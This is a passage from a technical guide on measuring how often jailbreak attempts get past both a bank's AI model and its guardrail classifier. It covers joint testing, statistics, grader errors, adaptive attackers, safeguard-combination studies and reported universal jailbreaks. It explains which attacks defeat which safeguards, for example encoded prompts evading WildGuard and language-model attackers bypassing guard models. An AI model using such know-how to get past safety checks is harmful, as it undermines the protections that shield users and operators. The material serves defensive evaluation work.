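The list also has to be safe in every context, which is difficult. "Yes, that is allowed" is usually harmless, but not when a customer has asked whether they can lend their account to a stranger. Each approved answer should therefore make sense and be safe on its own. The restriction also prevents the assistant from giving useful answers that aren't on the list.

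An assessor's beliefs about the two components can still be linked. If the model fails in testing because the bank misunderstood what counts as harmful, the approved list may contain the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a probability C that such a shared mistake makes both components useless:

chance that both fail ≤ C + (1 − C) × (failure rate) × (chance of imperfection)

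This has the same form as Eslamimehr's allowance for shared causes. For the bank, a C of 0.1% would raise the limit from 0.2% to about 0.3%. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that 1 in 100,000 could be a conservative value of C for a safety-critical system, which is also the recommended limit on claims about common-cause faults in British civil nuclear systems. A bank that has had a few people review a list of answers has much weaker evidence, so it should use a much higher value. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a component that is only "quasi-perfect".

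A learned classifier doesn't qualify, because its supplier has already attested that it misses 5% of harmful attempts. The chance that it is imperfect is 100%, so the formula gives 4% × 100%, the original limit of 4%. A single failure in testing rules out perfection, and a test without failures wouldn't help much either. Littlewood and Rushby look for evidence that covers every possible input, such as a formal proof that the program meets its specification, but nobody can write a complete specification of "harmful" for a classifier to meet.

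Yang's rule layer is fixed code that involves no learning, but it still missed 13.4% of the actions it should have blocked. Like a classifier, it has to recognize every dangerous action, whereas an approved list has to recognize only the permitted ones.

The argument may still apply to part of a system. Suppose 10% of harmful attempts on the bank's assistant aim to trigger a transfer above a customer's limit, and the payment software blocks all such transfers by comparing two numbers. If the model complies with 4% of these attempts and the comparison has a 5% chance of being flawed, these attempts contribute at most 0.02% to the leak rate instead of 0.4%. If the model also complies with 4% of the remaining attempts, the limit on the bank's overall leak rate falls from 4% to about 3.6%.

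## Measuring the leak rate on shared inputs

The bank can avoid assumptions about overlap by running its model and its guardrail on the same attempts and counting the leaks. This takes more work than reading two documents, but less than it may seem. Karne says that testing monitors on a model's actual answers takes "a few thousand samples and a judge".

### The procedure

1. Write down the harm policy, the versions of both components, the instructions given to the model, the classifier's threshold and the highest leak rate the bank will tolerate.
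2. Draw attempts at random from the kinds of attack that the claim will cover.
3. Send every attempt to the model with the bank's guardrail switched off, and store the answers. Leave on any filters that the model's supplier will also run in deployment.
4. Grade each answer against the harm policy.
5. Run the classifier on the same attempts at its deployed threshold. If it reads answers, give it the stored ones.
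6. Count the attempts on which the model complied and the classifier flagged nothing, and divide by the number of attempts.

Suppose the bank does this with 1,000 attempts and gets these results:

| | Classifier misses | Classifier flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model complies | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Model refuses | 38 | 922 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The measured error rates match both suppliers' figures exactly, at 4% for the model and 5% for the classifier. But the classifier missed 12 of the 40 attempts that the model complied with, a conditional miss rate of 30%. The leak rate is therefore 1.2%, six times the 0.2% estimated by multiplying the two error rates, and φ is about 0.23.

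The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% upper limit on the leak rate for 12 leaks in 1,000 attempts is 1.94%. Without the joint count, the lowest limit the bank could claim is 5.41%. A bank that tolerates a 2% leak rate could now accept the system, but one that tolerates only 1% could not.

The classifier has to be tested on exactly the text it would read in deployment, but test software can give it the wrong text when attackers disguise their requests. Zhang and colleagues tested the guardrail WildGuard on encoded attacks. When it read the encoded text, as it would in a real attack, it blocked 28% to 30% of them, and attacks on the whole system succeeded 25% to 48% of the time. When the test gave it the plain request behind the encoding, it blocked 98%, and attacks on the whole system succeeded 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to released test code that keeps only one version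 of each prompt, so even a careful tester who reuses the code can repeat the mistake without noticing.

The measured leak rate covers only the kinds of attempts tested. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This doesn't show that the benchmark prompts differ from real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks for comparison. The bank should therefore include harmful attempts from its own logs, although it will miss any that nobody recognized.

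### Running the classifier only where the model complied

A refused attempt cannot leak, whatever the classifier does, so the bank can run the classifier on only the 40 compliances and divide the 12 misses by all 1,000 attempts. This gives the same leak rate with 40 classifier calls instead of 1,000.

This shortcut requires a classifier that only passes or blocks. If the guardrail rewrites prompts, the model's stored answers are not the ones it would give in deployment. Long conversations cause a similar problem, because a block at the second message changes the rest of the conversation. In those cases, the bank has to test the model and classifier together.

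The same shortcut works on a test the model's supplier has already run. If the supplier shares the 40 attempts that succeeded out of 1,000, the bank can run its guardrail on them and count the leaks without querying the model. A supplier that doesn't want to release working jailbreaks to the bank could send them in confidence to the guardrail's supplier.

If the classifier reads only requests, the bank can also run the classifier first on all 1,000 attempts, then send the model only the 50 that the classifier missed. This finds the same 12 leaks with 950 fewer answers to generate and grade. It doesn't give the jailbreak rate or the conditional miss rate, so the full test is better for finding out why the system leaks.

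### How many attempts a clean result needs

If the true leak rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bank can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p once this chance is 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Attempts needed with no leaks |
|---|---|
| Leak rate below 1% | 299 |
| Leak rate below 0.2% | 1,497 |
| Leak rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |

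The middle row is the bank's product estimate. Kaur calculates that finding no leaks on the 520 prompts of AdvBench supports only the claim that the leak rate is below 0.57%, so such a result could not confirm the bank's estimate. If the true leak rate were 0.1%, a test of that size would still find no leaks 59% of the time.

These are minimum sizes, and a good system will often fail a test that allows no leaks. If the true leak rate is 0.1%, half the rate the bank wants to claim, a test of 1,497 attempts has only a 22% chance of finding no leaks. A plan that allows one leak needs 2,371 attempts for the same claim. The bank has to choose between the plans before it sees any results.

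### Rewrites of one request

Ten rewrites of one request, or ten prompts filled in from one template, provide less evidence than ten separate requests. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of rewrites per request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten rewrites per request and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 attempts provide about as much evidence as 526 independent ones.

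Resampling by request allows for this without an estimate of ρ. Suppose the 1,000 attempts are ten rewrites of each of 100 requests:

1. Draw 100 requests at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all ten rewrites of each request drawn, and calculate the leak rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the value that 95% of the results don't exceed.

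If the 12 leaks came from three requests, with four leaks each, this method gives an upper limit of 2.4% instead of 1.94%. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes it. Karne also resampled whole requests. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) expanded 60 original requests into 600 and grouped its errors by original request.

The method is approximate, and three leaking requests are very few to resample from. A stricter approach treats each request as a single trial that fails if any of its rewrites leaks. Three failures in 100 give an exact upper limit of 7.6%, which is higher than the limit from the separate rates.

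Resampling fails when there are no leaks, because every resample also has none and the upper limit comes out as zero. The bank should then base the limit on the number of separate requests rather than the number of attempts. If 2,995 attempts without a leak are all rewrites of 100 requests, they support only the claim that the leak rate is below 3%. The sample sizes in the table therefore refer to separate requests, each tried once.

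Repeated answers to one prompt need the same care. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card doesn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

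### Grading errors and missing grades

Most testers use a model to grade the answers. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four such graders with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier built for the purpose found 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it marked as harmful were harmless. Three small chat models found 6% to 65% of the harmful answers, although better instructions might have raised those figures.

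False alarms matter most when compliance is rare, because there are so many harmless answers to misjudge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the bank's grader detects 95% of harmful answers and wrongly marks 2% of harmless ones as harmful, an observed jailbreak rate of 4% corresponds to a true rate of about 2.2%. But the two error rates are estimates. If the 2% came from 4 errors on 200 harmless answers, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, which would be enough to account for all 40 apparent compliances. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their confidence interval.

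Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the share of the grader's "harmful" verdicts that are right. That share depends on how common harmful answers are. In Gao's test set, almost half the answers were harmful, and 84% of the purpose-built classifier's "harmful" verdicts were right. With the same error rates and only 4% harmful answers, about 20% of those verdicts would be right.

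For a test as small as the bank's, it is better to have people read the answers to the 50 attempts that the classifier missed. All the leaks are among those attempts, so people can count the leaks without relying on the automatic grader. This is a good reason to run the classifier on every attempt. If the bank runs it only on attempts where the model appeared to comply, it will miss any leak that the grader mistook for a refusal.

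Drawing several answers per prompt produces more false alarms if one harmful verdict is enough to count the prompt as a leak. With a 2% false alarm rate and eight harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 15% if the errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends collecting several answers marked as harmful for each request instead of stopping at the first.

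Graders sometimes return no verdict, for example when the grader is a chat model that declines to discuss the material. Bhardwaj and colleagues record these ungraded answers separately and leave them out of the denominator. That is reasonable for an estimate if the ungraded answers resemble the rest, but a grader may be most likely to decline the worst answers. For an upper limit, the bank should count an ungraded answer as a leak if the classifier missed it. Ten such answers would raise the count from 12 to 22. If the classifier returns no verdict, the right count depends on whether the application then blocks or passes the message.

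### Too few compliances

A well-trained model rarely complies with jailbreak attempts, so the tester has few compliances from which to estimate the classifier's miss rate. The 95% interval for 12 misses in 40 compliances runs from 17% to 47%. Narrowing it to about 26% to 35% would take 400 compliances, or 10,000 attempts at a jailbreak rate of 4%.

The upper limit on the leak rate doesn't have this problem, because it depends on the total number of attempts. With no leaks among 299 attempts, the bank can claim a rate below 1% even if the model complied only 12 times. But it can't apply the conditional miss rate to other traffic, since no misses in 12 compliances is consistent with a miss rate of up to 22%. To observe more compliances, it can test extra attempts of the kinds that succeed most often, then weight the leak rate for each kind by its share of traffic.

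Small samples also make it easy to miss dependence between the failures. With 12 compliances and a classifier that misses 5% of attempts overall, a significance test at the 5% level rejects independence only if there are at least three joint failures. If the conditional miss rate were really 20%, four times what independence implies, there would still be fewer than three joint failures 56% of the time. A reader of the report would then see that no correlation was detected and might multiply the two rates. Showing independence takes an equivalence test like Yang's, but the bank doesn't need one, because its count of leaks is valid whether or not the failures are independent.

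### Tuning and stopping

If the bank lowers the threshold until the classifier catches all 12 leaks, the same test will show no leaks, but that result gives little evidence of how many of the next 1,000 attempts will leak. Karne avoided this problem by setting thresholds on harmless prompts alone and, when fine-tuning a guardrail, by keeping all versions of a request together in either the training or the test data. If the bank uses some attempts for tuning and others for measurement, it should also keep all versions of a request in the same group.

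Choosing the best of several guardrails on one test set creates a similar bias. If the bank compares five and reports the limit for the best one, the Bonferroni correction raises the confidence level for each limit from 95% to 99%. For 12 leaks in 1,000, the limit rises from 1.94% to about 2.3%.

Stopping when the result looks good is harder to notice. Suppose the true leak rate is 1% and a team runs 299 attempts. If any attempt leaks, the team discards the run and starts again without changing the system. Each run has a 5% chance of being clean, so the chance of at least one clean run in ten is about 40%. *CELEUS* (2026) describes the same weakness in evaluation methods that keep updating a confidence interval until it is narrow enough.

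Bhardwaj and colleagues use a test that stays valid however often the team checks it, called a betting e-process. To test whether the leak rate is below 1%, the bank could start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.005 after each attempt that doesn't leak, and multiply it by 0.505 after each one that does. At a leak rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 1:

0.99 × 1.005 + 0.01 × 0.505 = 1

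The score then does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The bank can stop and claim "below 1%" as soon as the score reaches 20. This takes 601 attempts if there are no leaks, and each leak adds about 137 more. Multipliers of 1.01 and 0.01 would need only 302 clean attempts, but a single leak would add 463. The bank must choose the multipliers for each attempt before it sees the result. Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test uses the same score with multipliers tuned to one expected leak rate.

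This test allows attempts to depend on each other, but if the true leak rate is 1% or more, each attempt must have at least a 1% chance of leaking, given everything seen so far. Rewriting the same request can break this condition, because after nine harmless rewrites, the tenth may have much less than a 1% chance of leaking. In an extreme example by Bhardwaj and colleagues, where every outcome is a copy of the first, the test wrongly certifies the system half the time. The bank should therefore draw a new request at random for each attempt.

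*CELEUS* also gives intervals that stay valid under repeated checking, and it reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer graded samples than other methods. But it is a poor fit for rare leaks, because it adds a margin that depends on the size of the prompt pool when extending a result from that fixed pool to wider traffic. With 10,000 prompts and half of the permitted 5% error assigned to this step, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the leak rate.

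### Using results that suppliers have published

If both suppliers ran the same public prompts and released a result for each one, the bank can match the two files and do the joint count without running anything. Karne's release, which includes compliance labels and monitor scores for every request, shows that this is practical. But it leaves out the model's answers, so it isn't enough on its own to test a guardrail that reads answers.

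Two recent proposals would make such matching easier. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) defines a common file format with optional records of each prompt, output and score. The format also has fields for how the tester accessed the model and whether the tester was the developer. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, an archive that stores the original test item separately from the text the model received.

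That separation matters for a joint count. Two suppliers may both list "HarmBench item 57" even though one wrapped the request in a fictional story, so the bank should match the texts that the components received and report how many prompts it couldn't match. Test settings can also change scores. Batzner and colleagues note that LLaMA 65B had published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same benchmark because the testers used different evaluation software.

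A leak count from published results is exact for those prompts if the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same input and reads either the prompt alone or the same answers that the model's supplier graded. But because the prompts are public, both suppliers may have trained on them, which could make the count too low for new prompts. The bank can use the count to reject a bad pairing, but should test the pairing it chooses on new prompts.

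### When to measure again

A measured leak rate belongs to one pair of versions with one set of instructions and one threshold. Stored answers and scores reduce the work when only part of the system changes:

| Change | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|
| Classifier's threshold | Recount from the stored scores |
| Classifier's version | Run the new version on the stored attempts and answers |
| Model's version or instructions | Generate and grade new answers to all attempts, then run the classifier |
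| Harm policy | Regrade the stored answers, and add attempts for any new harms |
| New kind of attack in the traffic | Run new attempts through both components |

A new model version requires the most work because it may comply with different attempts, and the classifier's results on the 40 old compliances are weak evidence of how well it will catch the new ones. If the bank keeps using the stored attempts to choose thresholds and classifiers, they gradually become tuning data, and the bank needs fresh attempts.

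Srivastava proposes a rule for how quickly to react when a component that the evidence critically depends on changes. A patch requires a person to confirm that the result still holds, a minor change requires a new test by a stated deadline, and a major change invalidates the result immediately. These are illustrative defaults that nobody has validated. The rule also doesn't cover many small patches that add up to a large change, for which Srivastava suggests a separate limit.

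If a supplier does not disclose how large an update to a hosted model was, the bank should treat the update as major. Srivastava's register also gives each piece of evidence a review date and, where needed, an expiry date. The leak rate needs both dates even if neither the model nor the classifier changes, because attackers can find new methods.

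## Attackers who adapt and try repeatedly

The bank's measured leak rate of 1.2% is an average over 1,000 attempts it selected, but attackers choose their own attempts and reuse the ones that work. An attacker who finds one of the 12 attempts that leaked can send it again, and may then succeed almost every time.

In the difficulty model, a test on fixed prompts estimates the mean of A × B over those prompts, where A × B is the chance that a request gets past both components. An attacker with unlimited time would find the prompt with the highest A × B of all possible prompts. That value is 100% if even one prompt always gets past both components, and no test on a fixed set can rule out such a prompt.

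Tailoring prompts to a model can greatly increase how often it gives harmful answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave a small chat model 100 harmful requests with no safeguards in place. It gave harmful answers to 7% of them as written, and to 74% after an automated search tailored the prompts to the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of a fixed set of high-risk biology prompts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. Sol's low rate is unsurprising because OpenAI's attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra's rate measures its resistance to prompts that nobody had tailored to it, so OpenAI also tests with attackers that adjust to the model's answers.

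### Three questions about combined safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed's August 2026 study is the most direct test of combined safeguards against adaptive attackers. It separates three questions:

- If an attacker writes new prompts for each safeguard, can the same harmful goals be reached past all of them?
- Do two safeguards fail on the same prompt?
- How often does an attacker succeed against the assembled system?

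The first two questions can have different answers. For every goal, an attacker may be able to find a prompt that beats one safeguard and a different prompt that beats the other, but no single prompt will beat both if each safeguard catches the prompts that beat the other.

An earlier version of the study measured the overlap in goals but described it as failure on the same inputs. It also reused random seeds, which could make two safeguards look alike when neither affected the search. The current version fixes both problems. Yang seems to summarize an earlier version, in which some pair of safeguards still stood out.

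Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two open chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. The attackers knew which safeguard they faced. One attack was an automated search through many candidate prompts. In the other, a language model read the target's replies and revised its own prompts. The table shows how often each attack got a harmful answer from Vicuna.

| Safeguard | What it does | Automated search | Language-model attacker |
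|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks odd-looking text, without using a model | 74% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads the model's activations | 73% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations nearer the input | 75% | 21% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% |
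| Perturbation aggregator | Takes a majority vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | Classifies requests and answers | 3% | 19% |

The guard model is the closest to the bank's guardrail classifier, and it was the only safeguard that greatly reduced the automated search's success. But the language-model attacker succeeded against it six times as often as the search did, with only about 24 prompts per goal compared with the search's 720. The guard flagged most of the search's prompts as jailbreak attempts, but the attacker's rewritten requests resembled harmless ones.

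The guard seems to have added little protection against the language-model attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that 81% of the attacker's attempts failed against the guard, but 78% failed with no safeguard. The comparison isn't exact, because the attacker searched separately in each case. The refusal-priming prompt was useless against the automated search but the best defence against the language-model attacker, so an integrator who tested with only one attack would have picked the wrong safeguard for the other.

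### Overlap between separate attacks

The automated search involves chance, so two runs don't succeed on exactly the same goals. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times against Vicuna with no safeguard, and the correlation φ between runs averaged 0.62. The correlation between two safeguards' failures would have to exceed that level before it could be evidence of anything more than the attack succeeding on the same easy goals twice.

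No pair measurably exceeded the control level of 0.62. Five of the 21 pairs were above it, by at most 0.026, but the three comparisons used to set that level ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. With the language-model attacker, the control level was 0.30 and the largest excess was 0.03, which supports the same conclusion.

The safeguards' failures were still correlated in the 15 pairs without the guard, with φ between 0.49 and 0.65. Differences in how easily the attack could reach each goal with no safeguard accounted for 71% of this association by one method and 83% by another. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the first method gave only 34%, and the attack succeeded too rarely for a useful comparison with the control. A third run on Llama-2 overturned a result that had looked clear after two.

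An integrator shouldn't put these values of φ into the leak-rate formula, because the prompts that got past one safeguard differed from those that got past the other.

### Overlap on the same prompts

To measure failures on the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, collected from their searches. Four of the seven safeguards blocked few or none, so the user would nearly always have received the model's own answer. Two of these four blocked no prompts at all, so their φ of exactly 1 with each other doesn't show a perfectly shared blind spot.

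The results for Vicuna and the guard resemble the bank's joint count. Without a safeguard, Vicuna gave harmful answers to 73.5% of the 800 prompts. The guard failed to block 14 of them (1.75%). Multiplying the two rates gives 1.3%, and the measured leak rate was 1.4%. The product could not have been far off, because Vicuna complied so often that the leak rate would have been only 1.75% even if it had given harmful answers to every prompt the guard missed.

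Multiplying the two error rates worked on this fixed set, but a different attacker succeeded 19% of the time against the same model and guardrail. The choice of attack mattered far more here than any dependence between the failures.

On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but hardly changed which ones produced harmful answers, because most of the prompts it blocked would not have produced one anyway. Karne found the same weakness in monitors that mostly catch what the model already refuses.

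### Attacking the assembled system

Someone with each safeguard's results for each goal could predict that the assembled system will fail on the goals where every safeguard failed separately. This prediction accounts for overlap between the safeguards' failures, so it should be more accurate than multiplying their failure rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared it with the results of attacks on the assembled system.

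| System | Predicted | Strongest safeguard alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, six safeguards without the guard | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| Vicuna, likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Vicuna, both probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Vicuna, middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Vicuna, token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 59% | 65% | 66% |
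| Llama-2, six safeguards without the guard | 1.3% | 5.3% | 6.3% |

The prediction was too low every time. For the six safeguards on Vicuna, multiplying the separate rates would have given a much worse prediction, 14%. Each of those rates already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying counts those refusals six times.

With all seven safeguards on Vicuna, the attack succeeded on 2.3% of goals. The predicted rate was 1.7%, but the difference is too small to interpret. On Llama-2, the attack never succeeded in 300 attempts.

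Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the search could explain much of it. With a success rate of 74% and a φ of 0.62, two runs against Vicuna with no safeguard would both succeed on about 67% of goals, which is close to the prediction for three of the four pairs. The prediction counts a goal only if separate searches succeed against each safeguard, but an attacker needs only one search to succeed against the whole system. An integrator who matches two suppliers' results by harmful goal instead of by exact prompt would make the same mistake.

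Interactions did matter for false refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from the separate results that the seven safeguards together would refuse 60% of 100 harmless prompts. The assembled system refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own. On another 400 harmless prompts, it refused 99.5%, against a predicted 90%. The prompts came from sets designed to test for unnecessary refusals, so ordinary customers would probably see fewer of them. But two of the safeguards change the model's input, and separate tests can't show their effect in combination.

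### When the Fréchet limit fails

The Fréchet limit, which is the smaller of the two separate failure rates, is guaranteed to hold only when both rates are measured on the same inputs. It can fail when the rates come from different attacks. Suppose one supplier tests the guard with the automated search and attests 3%, and another tests the refusal-priming prompt with the language-model attacker and attests 7%. The limit for the two together appears to be 3%. But the language-model attacker beats the guard 19% of the time, so the limit for that attack is 7%, the smaller of 7% and 19%.

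Testing both components with the same kind of attack doesn't fully solve this, because the attacker can write new prompts for the combination. All four pairs on Vicuna, and the combination of six safeguards on Llama-2, leaked slightly more than their strongest member alone (for the first pair, 72.3% against 72.0%). These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the separate tests didn't rule them out.

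The limit would hold against adaptive attackers if each attested rate were the highest any attacker could achieve against that component, because any prompt that gets past both components also gets past the stronger one. But a supplier can attest only the highest rate its testers found, and the guard's rate rose from 3% to 19% when Alotaibi and Ahmed tried one more attack.

The limit can also fail if one layer changes what the other receives. On one set of 100 prompts, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 42 on its own and to 53 with the perturbation aggregator in front of it. The increase could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but it is also plausible that altering a prompt weakens the model's refusal, so that most of the altered copies get harmful answers and the majority vote selects one. The aggregator helped on Vicuna.

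If the bank's guardrail rewrites messages before passing them on, the model's 4% jailbreak rate no longer applies. If the model complied with 6% of the rewritten messages, leaks could reach the guardrail's miss rate of 5% of attempts, above the supposed limit of 4%.

### How far these results apply

Both target models date from 2023 and are very small by current standards. The tests used single messages, one set of 100 harmful goals and two kinds of attack, and Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that the results may not carry over to frontier models, commercial systems or long conversations. The attacks also used the model's internal probabilities, which the bank's customers can't see, so the success rates may be higher than the bank would see. But an attacker with more time or a better method could succeed more often.

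Grading adds some uncertainty. One of the researchers reviewed 618 answers, mostly difficult cases, and judged more of them harmful than the automatic graders had. Using the researcher's labels raised attack success rates by up to 6 percentage points, but still no pair without the guard had a higher rate than the control.

The method also works poorly on strong systems. If a safeguard almost never fails, there are too few failures to correlate, which is why Llama-2 with all seven safeguards gave no usable comparison. The finding that a component's error rate is specific to a particular attack and target therefore matters more for the bank than the exact percentages.

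### More than one attempt

An attacker can try repeatedly without learning anything from earlier attempts. If each attempt leaks with probability p, the chance of at least one leak in n attempts is at most n × p. This bound holds even if the attempts are dependent, because adding the probabilities includes every sequence with a leak and counts those with several leaks more than once. If the attempts are independent, the exact chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

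| Leak rate per attempt | Attempts | Highest possible chance of a leak | Chance if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 0.2% | 100 | 20% | 18.1% |
| 4% | 10 | 40% | 33.5% |
| 4% | 100 | 100% | 98.3% |

At a leak rate of 4%, n × p for 100 attempts is 400%, so the upper limit on the chance of a leak is 100%. The limit reaches 100% after 25 attempts at this rate, and after 500 at the product estimate of 0.2%. Assuming independence changes the figures only slightly, but it gives an exact probability instead of a limit. Without that assumption, the chance of a leak could be as low as p, because all the attempts might succeed or fail together.

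*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats new requests and repeats of one request separately, since some requests are easier to jailbreak than others. Suppose 10% of requests leak 40% of the time and the rest never leak, for an average leak rate of 4%. An attacker who tries ten random requests once each has a 33.5% chance of at least one leak, but one who tries a single random request ten times has only a 9.9% chance, because that request probably never leaks. An attacker who learns which requests work has a higher chance than either, and the p for later attempts is then higher than the value the bank measured.

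A model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so an attacker can still benefit from repeating it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested this by sending unchanged requests several times. The apparent success rate was 100% when the researchers checked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and about 42% when the researchers read the answers informally. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

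The same limits also give a range for the average success rate per attempt when a supplier reports only the rate over several attempts. OpenAI reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, in tests of hidden malicious instructions. The average rate per attempt must therefore be between 0.57% (8.5% ÷ 15) and 8.5%.

The bank can also reduce n, the number of attempts, by suspending accounts that the classifier flags. In the bank's joint test, the classifier flagged 950 of every 1,000 attempts, and 12 leaked. If attempts are independent and the bank suspends an account at the first flag, the chance of a leak before suspension is 12 ÷ (12 + 950), or about 1.2%. If it waits for the third flag, the chance is 3.7%. Without suspensions, 100 attempts would have a 70% chance of a leak.

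Suspensions affect honest customers too. At a false positive rate of 1%, a customer who sends 100 harmless messages has about an 8% chance of at least three flags, so a person should probably review the account before it is suspended. Attackers can also get around a suspension by opening new accounts. OpenAI uses account-level enforcement of this kind, including closer monitoring, restricted access and bans.

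### How developers and testers describe whole systems

Because a determined attacker can make thousands of attempts, developers and government testers often describe how hard a system is to break instead of giving a leak rate. They commonly report that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests.

Anthropic reports that testers found one universal jailbreak in the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers and none in the newer version, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. Testers did find one high-risk vulnerability in the newer version, or 0.005 per thousand attempts. Anthropic also reports that the newer system refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of use.

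The figure of 0.005 per thousand measures how often testers discovered a serious weakness, not the leak rate. An attacker who knows that weakness may be able to use it repeatedly.

Events after the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 show what such a statement does not rule out. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after launch, the US government restricted access because of a reported bypass.

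Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor because less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. The bypass did not contradict the earlier statement, because it was narrow. Anthropic thinks full robustness is probably impossible and aims to ensure that jailbreaks either are narrow or require a lot of resources to find.

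OpenAI reports that four outside companies tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. One part of OpenAI's own automated testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours and had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks, which it addressed, and it expects that some universal ones exist. It trains biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. Separate training is a sensible precaution, although separately written programs still failed together.

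Government testers often report how much effort it takes to break a model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), but the institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute's testers had broken through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

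The research nonprofit FAR.AI estimates a cost in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested each model with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 designed with expert guidance. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemistry or cybersecurity.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one |
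|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains, and applies only to an attacker using FAR.AI's tools in the same way. The test left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers. Its automatic grader missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had labelled, so the test may not have counted some universal ones. It also doesn't count a jailbreak as universal if it works on 70% of requests in every field, although such a jailbreak would be a disaster for a bank.

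Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, based on what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The scale helps developers decide which reported jailbreaks to fix first, but it doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed.

### What these statements can replace

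When a single success could cause the harm, evaluators can report how much effort went into attacking the system in place of a leak rate. Even a leak rate of 0.1% gives no useful limit on the chance of success if an attacker can make 10,000 attempts. It is then more informative to report that four experts attacked the complete system for a week and found nothing, provided the report also gives their access, their budget and what they would have counted as a success.

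The bank can't assume that a developer's statement applies to its own system. Anthropic's and OpenAI's results cover their own models with their own safeguards, and the bank may use a different guardrail or have access to a model without some of those safeguards. The harms that matter to the bank may also differ from those the developer tested. Anthropic lists fraud, scams and general financial crime as outside the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, though other classifiers may cover some of them. For the bank, a narrow jailbreak that helps with account fraud may matter more than a universal one for writing malware.

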